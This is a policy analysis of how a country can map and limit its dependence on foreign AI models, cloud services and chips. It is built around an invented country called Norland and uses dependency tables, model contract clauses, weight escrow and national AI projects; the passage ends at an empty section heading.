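Norland, an invented country, is negotiating an AI agreement with State A. Norland's tax office uses a hosted model to check returns. Its hospitals keep their records and X-ray service on a foreign company's cloud, in data centres inside Norland. Its air-defence system runs on the army's own computers, but a foreign manufacturer sends updates that enable it to recognise new aircraft and drones.

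A full map would have 18 rows, six for each service, but the table shows only the six rows that matter most. The gap is the replacement time minus the cover time, as in the calculation of losses from a cut-off.

| Service and layer | Yearly cost | Who can stop it | Legal power | Notice | Cover time | Replacement time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office: hosted model | €30m | Developer; State A | Contract; export controls | 60 days from developer, none from State A | 45 days | 90 days | 45 days |
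| Hospitals: cloud software | €20m | Provider; State A | Contract; sanctions | 60 days from provider, none from State A | 3 days | 180 days | 177 days |
| Hospitals: open-weight X-ray model, with a spare copy at the ministry | Free | State B can withhold the next version | Export controls | None | 2 years | 90 days | None |
| Air defence: replacement chips | €5m | State A | Export controls | None | 3 years | 1 year | None |
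| Air defence: updates | €3m | Manufacturer; State C | Contract; arms-export law | 30 days from manufacturer, none from State C | 90 days | 1,000 days | 910 days |
| Air defence: online delivery of updates | Included | Cloud company; State A | Contract; sanctions | None | 90 days | 7 days | None |

The most dangerous gap is in the air-defence updates, which cost a tenth as much as the tax office's model. The system accepts only updates digitally signed by the manufacturer, so no other company could supply them after a cut-off, and Norland would have to buy a different system. The radars would keep working, but within about three months new types of drone might get through. A hostile neighbour that knew about the cut-off could wait until then to attack.

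Losing the hospital cloud would do more harm in the first week, and a country with no hostile neighbours could reasonably treat that gap as the most urgent. But Norland has a hostile neighbour. Its hospitals could go back to paper and send some patients abroad, with serious delays and mistakes, but its army has no substitute for a system that can recognise what is flying towards a city.

A contract's price is a poor guide to how dangerous the dependency is, because price mostly reflects how much the customer uses. The tax office pays €30 million because the model reads every return in the country, but several developers sell similar models, so the office could switch within 90 days. The air-defence manufacturer made its money when it sold the system and charges little for updates, so negotiators who worked through the contracts from most to least expensive would reach the most dangerous gap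 last.

Sorting the list by state shows State A in four of the six rows and in all three services, while sorting it by company would show no overlap between the services. State A can even interfere with the updates from State C, because the manufacturer sends them through a State A cloud company. That dependency is harmless, since the manufacturer could send the files by courier within a week.

State A can stop both the tax office's model and the hospitals' cloud, and together these dependencies are more serious than their separate rows show. Suppose the same government engineers would have to move both services and could work on only one at a time. If they moved the hospitals first, the tax office would get its model back after 270 days instead of 90, and its gap would grow from 45 days to 225. If they moved the tax office first, the hospitals would be without their cloud for 267 days. One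 party that can stop two services can therefore do more damage than two parties that can each stop one, unless those two act together.

### Reading the draft alongside the map

A clause can lengthen or shorten a gap without naming a particular service. Clauses like the invented examples below are worth looking for because each changes an entry in the map or leaves a dangerous one unchanged.

| Warning sign | Invented clause | Effect on the map |
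|---|---|---|
| "Shall" against "may" | "The Buyer shall adopt the Supplier State's export rules. The Supplier State may consider this when it decides on licences." | The supplier state can refuse every licence without breaking the agreement |
| Duties on one side only | "The Buyer shall give 90 days' notice of any change to its data rules." | With no matching duty, notice from the supplier state stays at zero |
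| Outside standards "as amended" | "Data centres shall meet the Supplier State's security standard, as amended from time to time." | The supplier state can add conditions that the buyer must meet to keep its supply |
| Consultation about third countries | "The Buyer shall consult the Supplier State for 60 days before buying AI systems from a third country." | Replacement time may grow by 60 days |
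| Silence on updates | "The Supplier shall keep the Model available for five years." | The buyer has no right to security fixes, or to keep a particular version |
| Termination faster than replacement | "Either party may end this Agreement on 30 days' notice." | A service that takes longer than that to replace may stop |

Negotiators can quantify the last few. If Norland's hospitals could not begin to move until a 60-day consultation ended, their gap would grow from 177 days to 237. If State A ended the agreement on 30 days' notice and Norland started work at once, the hospitals would be without their cloud for 147 days, which is 180 days minus 30 days of notice and 3 days of cover.

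Some of these clauses are reasonable. A security standard that nobody could amend would soon be out of date, so the buyer should mainly ask who writes the amendments and how long the buyer would have to comply. A duty that binds only one side can also be fair if only that side receives chips that smugglers might resell.

"Shall" can also be weaker than it looks. A supplier state that "shall endeavour" to provide chips has to try, but does not have to succeed. A promise to supply "unless the Supplier State determines that its security requires otherwise" gives the recipient very little protection, because the supplier decides when the exception applies.

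Limits on dealing with third countries deserve particular attention because their harm appears only after access is cut off. Song and colleagues report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on collaboration with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. The United States has security reasons for requesting these limits, but they probably lengthen the time needed to replace any Emirati service whose quickest substitute would be Chinese.

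### The Oxford test of compute sovereignty

Governments can also use existing tools to check parts of a dependency map. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers linked to the University of Oxford, proposes checking how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

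They applied the test to three American, three Chinese and three European cloud providers, which together had about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarises the results. The nine companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. The table gives the findings and applies the same questions to two of Norland's services.

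| Question | Finding | Norland's hospitals | Norland's air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the compute in the country? | 33 countries had some | Yes | Yes |
| Does a domestic company or body own it? | Only the United States, China and a few European countries had domestic providers | No | Yes |
| Are the chips from a domestic supplier? | Most were from Nvidia | No | No |

The answers differ sharply from question to question. Of the 33 countries, 24 had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine could only run them. Brazil was the only South American country with any of these cloud regions, and South Africa was the only African one. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*, which gives a total of 32 countries, reports that American companies operated 87 AI hubs. Only 26 hubs were in the United States, so about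 60 of the American companies' hubs were abroad.

Hawkins and colleagues argue that the right choice among their three questions depends on a government's aims. They also argue that attracting data centres makes the supply of compute more secure but uses energy, water and land.

The test corrects the belief that a data centre on home soil is under home control, but it leaves out too much for an agreement. It covers neither updates nor models, and gives no cover or replacement times. Norland's air defence scores better on it than the hospitals do, because the army owns the computers, yet air defence has the most dangerous gap. The test also counts a cloud region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The researchers point out that their census misses smaller local providers, which may be important in their home markets.

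### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) covers a single service in much more detail. The Commission wrote it for a tender to supply the EU's own institutions, and now encourages other public and private organisations to use it. It has eight objectives, covering ownership, law, data and AI, operations, supply chain, technology, security and the environment. For each objective, an evaluator gives the service one of five Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEAL).

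| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law |
| SEAL-1 | EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce; control remains foreign |
| SEAL-2 | EU law applies, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | Foreign control is marginal |
| SEAL-4 | The EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependency |

A service's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. The Commission also calculates a weighted score for comparing services that reach the required minimum. Supply chain counts for 20 per cent; ownership, operations and technology for 15 per cent each; law, data and security for 10 per cent each; and the environment for 5 per cent. A service that scored nothing on operations and full marks on everything else would still get 85 per cent. A buyer that looked only at the score could choose a cloud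 that Europeans could not run on their own, so the Commission was right to set a minimum level as well.

Under the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, evaluators ask 19 of the 43 questions separately for each technical layer, and look beyond the bidder to its subcontractors and suppliers. According to the guidance, if the foreign technology company breaks off contact, a SEAL-2 service continues but no longer gets updates or security fixes.

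In April 2026, the Commission awarded the contracts, worth up to €180 million over six years. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that three of the four winners reached SEAL-3. The fourth, a group led by Belgium's Proximus that uses Google's technology through S3NS, reached SEAL-2, the minimum. Choosing four suppliers also reduced the risk of relying on any one of them.

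The announcement overstates the protection when it describes SEAL-3 services as immune from disruption by suppliers outside the EU. The later guidance states that SEAL-4 is unrealistic for now because Europe still depends on others for chips and hardware. A SEAL-3 provider might therefore keep its present service running after a cut-off but be unable to replace its chips. The guidance also states that the Commission relied on bidders' descriptions of themselves, which took a lot of work to check.

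The framework has a more basic limitation for a country outside the EU, because it treats European control as safe. An Indian refinery lost its Microsoft services over EU sanctions. Norland could replace "EU" with "Norland" throughout the framework, but few of the services it could buy would then rate above SEAL-1. It would learn more by asking which foreign state could stop each service.

The framework also rates one service at a time and does not measure cover or replacement time in days. Three ministries could each buy a different SEAL-2 cloud without noticing that all three needed updates from the same American company. The EU may soon put similar grading into law. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would set four sovereignty tiers, with ownership and location rules that depend on how sensitive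 the infrastructure is.

### Testing the map by disconnecting

Many of the times in a dependency map are guesses by people who have never seen the service stop. Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and procedures will work together. West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, similarly argue for realistic exercises, which can reveal problems that checklists miss. Both pieces are about cyberattacks on government agencies, but their argument applies at least as well to a supplier cutting off service, which few officials have experienced.

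Norland could begin with a copy of one hospital's systems, filled with fictional patient records. Engineers would block everything the cloud provider supplies, including logins, certificates, updates and telephone support. They could then set the copy's clock forward by 30, 90 and 200 days, so that many expired certificates and missed licence checks would show up in an afternoon.

If the copy survived, a real hospital could disconnect for a few hours on a quiet Sunday. It would need extra doctors on duty, the provider's engineers standing by, and an outside supervisor who could stop the exercise and would have to record what failed. If the hospital's emergency records were on a server in the basement but staff could open them only with the cloud provider's login, the cover time would be about 90 minutes instead of three days. The gap would barely change when measured in days, but the hospital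 would lose the time it had counted on to call in staff and move its sickest patients.

Disconnecting the hospital tests only the cover time. To test the replacement time, engineers would have to restore the hospital on another supplier's cloud. If one team took 12 days and Norland had 60 hospitals of the same size, that team would need 720 days to restore them all. Norland would need four such teams to meet the 180-day replacement time in its map.

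To find out whether 90 days of cover is realistic, the army could withhold updates from a training copy of its air-defence system, play it recordings of newer drones and measure how many it misses. It should not disconnect a working system for the test, because that could leave a city unprotected.

Real disconnection exercises have taken place, but outsiders cannot always learn much from them. In December 2019 Russia's communications ministry said it had tested whether the country's internet could work without the global network, and that ordinary users had noticed nothing. The ministry published few details, so it is hard to know how much it disconnected. It also judged its own exercise, which tested the network rather than AI services. EU law requires banks to test their plans for leaving suppliers of critical technology, but does not expressly require them to disconnect anything.

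Accidental outages can provide some of the same information. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including several British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority. Officials can use such outages to find services missing from their map, and compare the length of each outage with the cover time they had recorded.

A government has to repeat these checks because dependencies change after the contract starts. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, warn that updates and links to outside services can gradually bring foreign dependencies into a model that began without any. It makes sense to review the map after every major update or change of subcontractor, and before renewing an agreement.

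The finished map also needs protection, because a supplier state or an enemy could use it to find where a cut-off would do the most damage. Norland might gain by publishing that its hospitals had passed a disconnection exercise, because a supplier state that believed the result would expect a threat to achieve less. But Norland should keep the 910-day gap in its air defences secret.

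## Which clauses and technical measures limit a supplier's leverage?

Norland's dependency map shows a gap of 177 days for its hospitals' cloud, 45 days for the tax office's model and 910 days for air-defence updates. Its negotiators can try to close these gaps with continuity clauses, which limit when and how a supplier may stop supply or require it to continue supply during a dispute. Its engineers can also set up services to keep running whatever the supplier does. Clauses usually cost less than technical measures, but they only work if the supplier and its government obey them, so most countries will need both.

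### Seven terms to ask for

Norland needs most of these terms in both a treaty with State A and its contract with the company, because the company cannot block a sanctions order and a treaty between governments does not stop the company from retiring a model.

| Term | What it changes | Who must sign | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds | Rules out a cut-off over an unrelated dispute, such as a tax | State and company | One vague ground, such as "national security", covers everything |
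| Notice and time to correct | Lets the customer fix a breach before supply stops | State and company | The supplier calls every case an emergency |
| Narrowest sufficient restriction | Stops one account or function instead of the whole service | State and company | The company cannot tell users apart, so it stops them all |
| Wind-down at least as long as the replacement time | Gives the customer time to move | State and company | The service stays on, but security fixes stop |
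| Protection for essential services | Keeps hospitals running while other customers lose access | State and company | The hospitals share a login system with a ministry that loses its account |
| Independent review | Lets someone outside the dispute check the facts | State, above all | The decision comes too late, or the state ignores it |
| Compensation | Makes a cut-off more expensive for the supplier | Whoever might order the cut-off | The contract excuses a company that obeys its government |

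The dependency map shows how long a wind-down should be. Norland's hospitals need 177 days to move. If the same engineers then have to move the tax office, a wind-down of 225 days would cover both services. Asking for several months has precedent, since the United States gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with the International Criminal Court, even though it was trying to punish the court. The wind-down clause also has to cover security fixes, technical support and the right to copy data out.

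Compensation is mainly useful for making officials think before they cut off a service, since it would not get the hospitals' X-rays read. A refund of the hospitals' cloud fees would come to only about €55,000 a day. If State A instead owed €500,000 a day for an unjustified cut-off, an 18-day mistake would cost it €9 million, which is little enough to risk in a real emergency but enough to justify checking the evidence first. Norland would be wise to ask State A to place the money with a neutral bank in advance.

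Reviewers have to be quick. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for a trade panel's report, but commercial arbitration can be much faster. Under the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator is supposed to decide on interim measures within five days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a US agency to assess the security risks of advanced models, with new legal powers for emergencies and safeguards against industry influence. Such an agency could have tested the jailbreak behind the June 2026 order. Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether any third party validated the claims about that jailbreak. But a purely American agency might give little weight to a Norwegian or Malaysian hospital's losses, so a dependent country should also ask for a reviewer from outside the supplier state.

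### What Chavez wants Washington to promise

In July 2026 Chavez, who has held senior policy jobs at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, proposed that the United States keep its powers to cut off services and demand data but bind itself to rules for using them. The rules would protect allies and trusted partners that keep their own security commitments, and would focus on systems whose failure would harm the public, such as health care and critical infrastructure.

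The government could cut off a partner that stole model weights, evaded sanctions, let banned users access the technology, used it for forbidden military or spying purposes, suffered a serious security breach or took "similar damaging actions". It would normally have to give notice and let the partner fix the problem first, but could act faster in a narrowly defined emergency. Before a full cut-off, officials would have to try lesser steps, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover to another system. Even then, essential public services would keep running.

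If the danger came from a model rather than a particular customer, the government would have to justify the breadth of its order. Where possible, it would restrict certain uses, institutions or users instead of all foreigners.

Chavez wants American criminal investigators seeking data from a foreign ministry or hospital to ask it directly, or through its government, before they approach its cloud provider. The customer would get notice and a chance to object. Justice Department guidance has favoured asking the customer first since 2017. Notice would defeat the purpose of secret intelligence collection, so in those cases Chavez wants Congress to write the existing privacy safeguards into law and protect the people who review complaints.

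The United States has accepted outside supervision of a similar power before. In 2006 the New York Times revealed that the Treasury was collecting European data from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use. Allied governments then obtained limits on the programme and European oversight of each request for data.

The phrase "similar damaging actions" in Chavez's proposal partly reopens the list of grounds. The proposal also sets no deadlines, names no one to decide whether an emergency is real, and does not mention compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. Washington might also not count Malaysia as a trusted partner.

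### What the supplier state would give up

Some emergencies are too urgent for advance notice. If attackers were using a new jailbreak to break into power stations, a state could not reasonably wait 30 days for a customer to correct the problem. A clause can let the state act at once in such cases but make its order expire after a few days unless a reviewer confirms it. Similarly, a restraining order that an American judge issues without notifying the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. The June 2026 letter, by contrast, applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

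A notice period could also help a smuggler, who might use the time to move chips out of the country. The supplier state can reduce this risk by freezing new deliveries on the day it gives notice and sending inspectors to count the chips already there. Meanwhile, it can keep supplying spare parts and fixes so that the hospital's machines continue to work.

A developer needs to act faster against the theft of model weights, because it cannot recall a stolen copy. If it finds an intruder in a data centre that holds its weights, it should be able to disconnect that data centre immediately. Cutting off service to the country's hospitals afterwards would not get the weights back, so this ground for suspension should cover only the compromised site and the people responsible.

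Better drafting cannot answer a supplier state's objection that the clause would reduce its bargaining power, because that is the clause's purpose. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes models, chips and infrastructure as new instruments of American influence, and reports that the White House now judges allies by how they can help the United States win the AI race. An administration that thinks this way has an obvious reason to avoid commitments that limit its leverage.

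A supplier's leverage is worth less if using it drives customers away. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the June order undermined the government's own programme for exporting American AI. Chavez also thinks an American assurance could influence the European Union's cloud rules now, while the EU is still writing them, but would change little later.

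The administration denies having much of this power. In a diplomatic cable quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to argue that there is "no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses of a model is not a kill switch. If the government really means to pause only narrow uses, it would give up little by promising to do no more. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also rejects the idea that the June order was a deliberate kill switch against allies, but still sees a security problem that needs governance.

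The supplier state could also get something in return for accepting such limits. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that the United States could offer assured access to the most advanced AI in exchange for safety and security commitments, though it names trust in American assurances as a major obstacle. This looks like a good exchange for a supplier state that expects to sell to the same countries for decades, but less attractive to a government that wants one large concession before the next election.

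Norland should ask Beijing for the same terms. According to The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, China is considering limits on overseas access to its best models. China's promises would be harder to enforce than American ones, so outside review and copies of the models inside Norland would matter even more.

### How a supplier can stop misuse without stopping everything

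A supplier that finds criminals using a hospital's account on a Sunday night should be able to act without waiting for a committee. It can do so without withdrawing the model, by blocking one request, suspending one user, closing one account, switching off one function or going back to an earlier version.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it added another option, a fallback to an older model. Anthropic says that if the new filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. A doctor whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer, though it may be slightly worse.

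Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A continuity clause could, for example, allow a whole model to be withdrawn only when a jailbreak scored high on the first three. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first, because weaker models found the same flaws. An outside body should do the scoring, since a developer benefits from low scores for its own model.

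Suppliers also need information to detect misuse. Anthropic requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. It cannot do this for a customer, such as a hospital, that runs the model on its own machines. The two sides could agree that the hospital will keep its own records for 30 days and open them to a joint inspection if the developer has a specific suspicion. If the hospital refuses the inspection, the developer could withhold the next version without disabling the current one.

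None of this requires an unlimited power to cut customers off. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Weights held locally or in deposit

Developers of closed models rarely let a customer hold a working copy, but OpenAI has done so. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, were for a supercomputer on a classified network with no outside connection.

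*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement for allies, in which a licensed organisation in each partner country would receive an advanced model and run it for local users. This would protect those users if the link to the developer failed, but each additional copy gives thieves another target.

A developer that refuses to hand over a working copy may agree to deposit a locked one with an independent agent. A deposit for Norland's hospitals could work like this:

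1. The developer encrypts the weights, together with the software and settings needed to run them, and stores them in a vault in Norland.
2. It splits the key into three parts, any two of which unlock the files. The developer, the agent and an arbitrator each hold one.
3. Before sealing the vault, engineers run the copy on a set of old scans and check that it gives the same answers as the hosted model.
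4. After a cut-off, Norland asks for the copy. The developer has two days to object, for example by presenting evidence that Norland tried to steal the weights.
5. If the developer does not object, or the arbitrator rejects its objection, the agent and the arbitrator combine their parts of the key.

The developer does not need to take part, because its government might forbid it to help. But American law can apply to the weights even after they leave the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. A similar order would probably cover an agent in Switzerland that sent the weights to Norland, and an agent in Norland that gave them to the health ministry. American export rules also generally treat knowingly passing on a key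 the same way as passing on the technology it unlocks.

State A should therefore license the release when the developer makes the deposit. State A could still revoke the licence, so an unlocked copy already running in the hospital is much safer.

Even a successful release may not restore the service. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The weights would fit in the memory of roughly eighteen H100s, but the recommendation is higher partly because a busy service also needs memory and speed to answer many users at once. If Norland tried to buy the chips only after a cut-off, it might need a licence from the state that imposed it.

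The hospital also needs serving software, which spreads the model across the chips and manages incoming requests, and engineers who can repair it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours each, plus cover for holidays and illness. Turning a deposit into a working service could easily take months if nobody has practised doing it.

Weights also do little to help a country develop the next model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) says that an organisation can train existing weights further, but needs the original training materials to rebuild the model with different data or a different design. It warns that an organisation relying on other developers' weights may reach a "dead end" if releases stop. This limit is acceptable for a hospital that needs two years to arrange a replacement, but a country that wants to keep up with the leading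 models would need much more than deposited weights.

### Spare parts, portable data and a second supplier

Spare chips are the simplest protection against a supplier's refusal to sell more. If Norland's army uses 1,000 chips and 5 per cent fail each year, 150 spares will last about three years. But the agreement has to permit the stock. India's 1963 nuclear agreement limited how much fuel it could store, and a state worried about smuggling might want to limit spare chips in the same way. Regular inspections of the warehouse would be a better solution than a limit.

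Portable data and code shorten the replacement time. If the hospitals copy their records out of the cloud every night, they avoid a transfer of several weeks after the cut-off. If their engineers also keep scripts that can rebuild the hospitals' systems on another company's cloud, they can skip much of the manual work. Encryption keys that only the hospitals hold protect against compelled disclosure but do not add cover time.

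Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model. They also recommend storing the weights locally and regularly testing the switch from one system to another. They point out that the United States takes similar precautions. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

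A second supplier is useful only if it has spare capacity. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that countries cannot stockpile AI capability, and that exporters may cut back foreign supply when computing power is scarce, then blame technical constraints that are hard to disprove. Norland would therefore have to pay to reserve capacity it might never use.

The table lists the estimated cover time that each measure could add for Norland's hospitals. The estimates assume that the hospitals have machines ready to run the local or deposited model, that the second supplier has a one-year standby contract, and that the deposited model takes ten days to release and start.

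| Measure | Chip refusal | Cloud cut-off | Model withdrawal | Harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180-day wind-down clause | 180 days of spare parts | 180 days | 180 days | None |
| Right to postpone updates | None | None | None | 180 days on the old version |
| Stock of spare chips | 3 years | None | None | None |
| Model running on local machines | None | 2 years for X-rays, none for records | 2 years | 2 years on the old version |
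| Deposited weights | None | 2 years for X-rays, after a 10-day break | 2 years, after a 10-day break | 2 years on the old version, after a 10-day break |
| Nightly local copy of data and code | None | 30 days of basic access to records | None | None, but staff can restore damaged records |
| Tested second supplier | 1 year, if it rents out computing power | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Customer-held keys | None | None | None | None |

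These periods add up only when the hospital can use one protection after another. If State A honours a 180-day wind-down, the hospital can switch to its local model when the wind-down ends and get the full length of both. But the local model needs working chips, so a hospital with weights it can use for two years and chips that will last six months gets only six months of cover from that model.

The 910-day gap in Norland's air defences is much harder to close, because only the manufacturer can sign updates. Norland could ask the manufacturer to deposit its update tools and signing key, but State C might fear that these would reveal how to fool its own radars. Norland might do better to ask for permission to write and sign recognition files for new drones without seeing the rest of the code. A similar Emirati agreement reportedly lets the country connect its own munitions to the Rafale.

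### A model clause, tested against the June order

The invented clause below combines most of these terms. State A, Norland and the developer would all sign it.

> 1. State A and the Developer may restrict the Service only because of sanctions evasion, diversion to banned users, prohibited military use, theft of weights, serious misuse, or a fault that creates a serious danger to the public.
> 2. They must use the narrowest restriction that deals with the problem.
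> 3. They must give Norland 30 days' notice, state the facts and the legal power they rely on, and let Norland correct the problem.
> 4. In an emergency they may act at once, but the restriction ends after seven days unless a panel of three, with a neutral chair, confirms it.
> 5. The accounts of hospitals and other essential services listed in the annex stay connected to the Service or to an earlier model, unless an account is itself the source of the danger.
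> 6. A permanent stop takes effect after 225 days. Security fixes and data transfers continue until then.
> 7. State A now licenses the release of the deposited model for use after any stop lasting more than three days.
> 8. Whoever orders a restriction that the panel finds unjustified pays Norland €500,000 for each day it lasted.
> 9. Norland admits inspectors, protects the weights and reports misuse within 24 hours. If it does not, the panel may suspend its rights under this clause.

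Suppose Norland's hospitals had been using Fable 5 under this clause, with the United States as State A, when the Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The clause would not have prevented this, because the department could have called the jailbreak a dangerous fault and used the emergency procedure.

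The annex would have made the biggest difference that evening. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check users' nationality, but it could have left a list of named accounts switched on without that check. The government used this method two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the government's letter of 26 June exempted the organisations in an annex, including their foreign employees, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the risk of diversion. With a list agreed in advance, the hospitals could have kept access to either Fable 5 or an older Claude model from the start.

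The clause would also have required the department to give its reasons. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Unless the panel confirmed the restriction, it would have ended on 19 June, 11 days before the government lifted it. The panel might have confirmed it, particularly if officials presented classified evidence that Norland could not see or answer.

The clause would fail if the American government ignored it. Anthropic would almost certainly obey a government order over a contract with Norland, and the government could revoke the licence for the deposit the same evening. The tax office had 45 days of cover, so it could have waited out the 18 days. A hospital with three days of cover would have gone 15 days without the service unless it had a model running on its own machines or a second supplier ready.

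The same clause would still give the supplier state enough power to respond to a more serious emergency. If criminals were using a jailbreak to shut down power stations, State A could withdraw the model from every other customer within minutes and move the hospitals to an earlier model without the fault. It would then have a week to show the panel its evidence, and could keep the model offline for as long as the panel agreed the danger remained.

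## Do domestic systems, open models or joint arrangements reduce the dependence?

During the June 2026 order, a hospital with a suitable model on its own machines could have kept reading X-rays regardless of what its supplier had promised. Governments can extend this protection by building national systems, requiring domestic ownership, adopting open-weight models or sharing resources with other countries. Each option removes one dependency but usually leaves or creates another.

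| Option | Layer it mainly frees | Main cost | What the country then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data centre and model | Cloud software, model | About $2 million a year to run a large model; over $100 million to train a leading one | Foreign chips and spare parts |
| Domestic ownership rules | Cloud software | Fewer services to choose from | A few domestic companies, and their foreign suppliers |
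| Open-weight model | Model | Chips and engineers | The developer's next release |
| Joint arrangement | Whichever layer the partners supply | Capacity that stands ready for others | The partners' decisions in a crisis |

### Training a model and running one

Running an existing model costs far less than training a leading one. The table below assumes that a country rents chips at $4 an hour each, a round figure that is probably too high for older chips.

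| Task | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run Kimi K3 for a year on 64 chips | 0.56 million | $2.2 million |
| Train A.X K1, a South Korean model | 1.8 to 2.7 million | $7 million to $11 million |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 28 million | $111 million |

A group led by SK Telecom trained the A.X K1 model from scratch in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token (a word or part of a word). A.X K1 uses 33 billion of its 519 billion weights at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the level that the AI Diffusion Rule treated as the frontier in January 2025.

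The last row therefore understates what a country would need to compete today. Leading developers have almost certainly gone well beyond 10²⁶ operations since then. They also pay for failed experiments, data and staff, and they repeat much of this work within about a year. CNAS found that ten countries account for about 90 per cent of disclosed spending on national AI projects, and that other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. One $111 million training run could use up a third of such a budget.

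Many more governments could run a model. If one 64-chip system could serve all 60 of Norland's hospitals, it would cost each hospital about $37,000 a year, plus a share of the engineers' salaries. The chips would have to be in Norland, though, because renting them abroad would bring back the risk of a sudden cut-off.

More governments are training their own models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch now make up about 40 per cent of national model projects. All of them lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

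A weaker model can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the adapted model now translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. A national model that reads X-rays well would protect hospitals even if it could not write software. Keeping such a project going may be harder, since Stanford FSI finds that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

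Data projects are the least common type in the index, at 9 per cent. Yet a national collection of labelled X-rays would help a health ministry test or adapt any supplier's model, and no foreign state could withhold the collection.

### Foreign partners in national projects

The CNAS index covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it launched in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The August update covers 184 projects in 67 countries. Among the infrastructure and model projects, 63 per cent disclose at least one foreign partner, down from 69 per cent in April. Four-fifths of those that disclose a foreign partner involve an American company, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects have an American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

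About half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner. This may reflect growing independence, or some projects may have left their suppliers out of their announcements.

CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves its exposure to another layer of American technology. That is true of most projects, but moving the exposure from cloud software to chips still gives a government time to negotiate or find another supplier. A cloud provider can lock out a hospital within minutes, whereas the hospital's own machines would keep working for years if a chipmaker refused new sales.

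Some national projects still depend on a foreign operator. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" runs on Oracle's cloud and uses more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The data stay in the emirate, but the index lists Oracle as the operator, so a US government order could probably stop the service quickly.

Many national models are also built on foreign ones. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model. None of these countries would lose its current model if the foreign developer stopped publishing models, but each would have to find a new base for its next one.

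Chavez, whose proposals for American assurances came up earlier, wrote the index with two co-authors. All three want Washington to become other countries' preferred partner for national AI, and the finding that full independence is unrealistic suits their argument. The finding is still hard to dispute, since even the United States relies on chips made in Taiwan.

### The EU's four assurance levels

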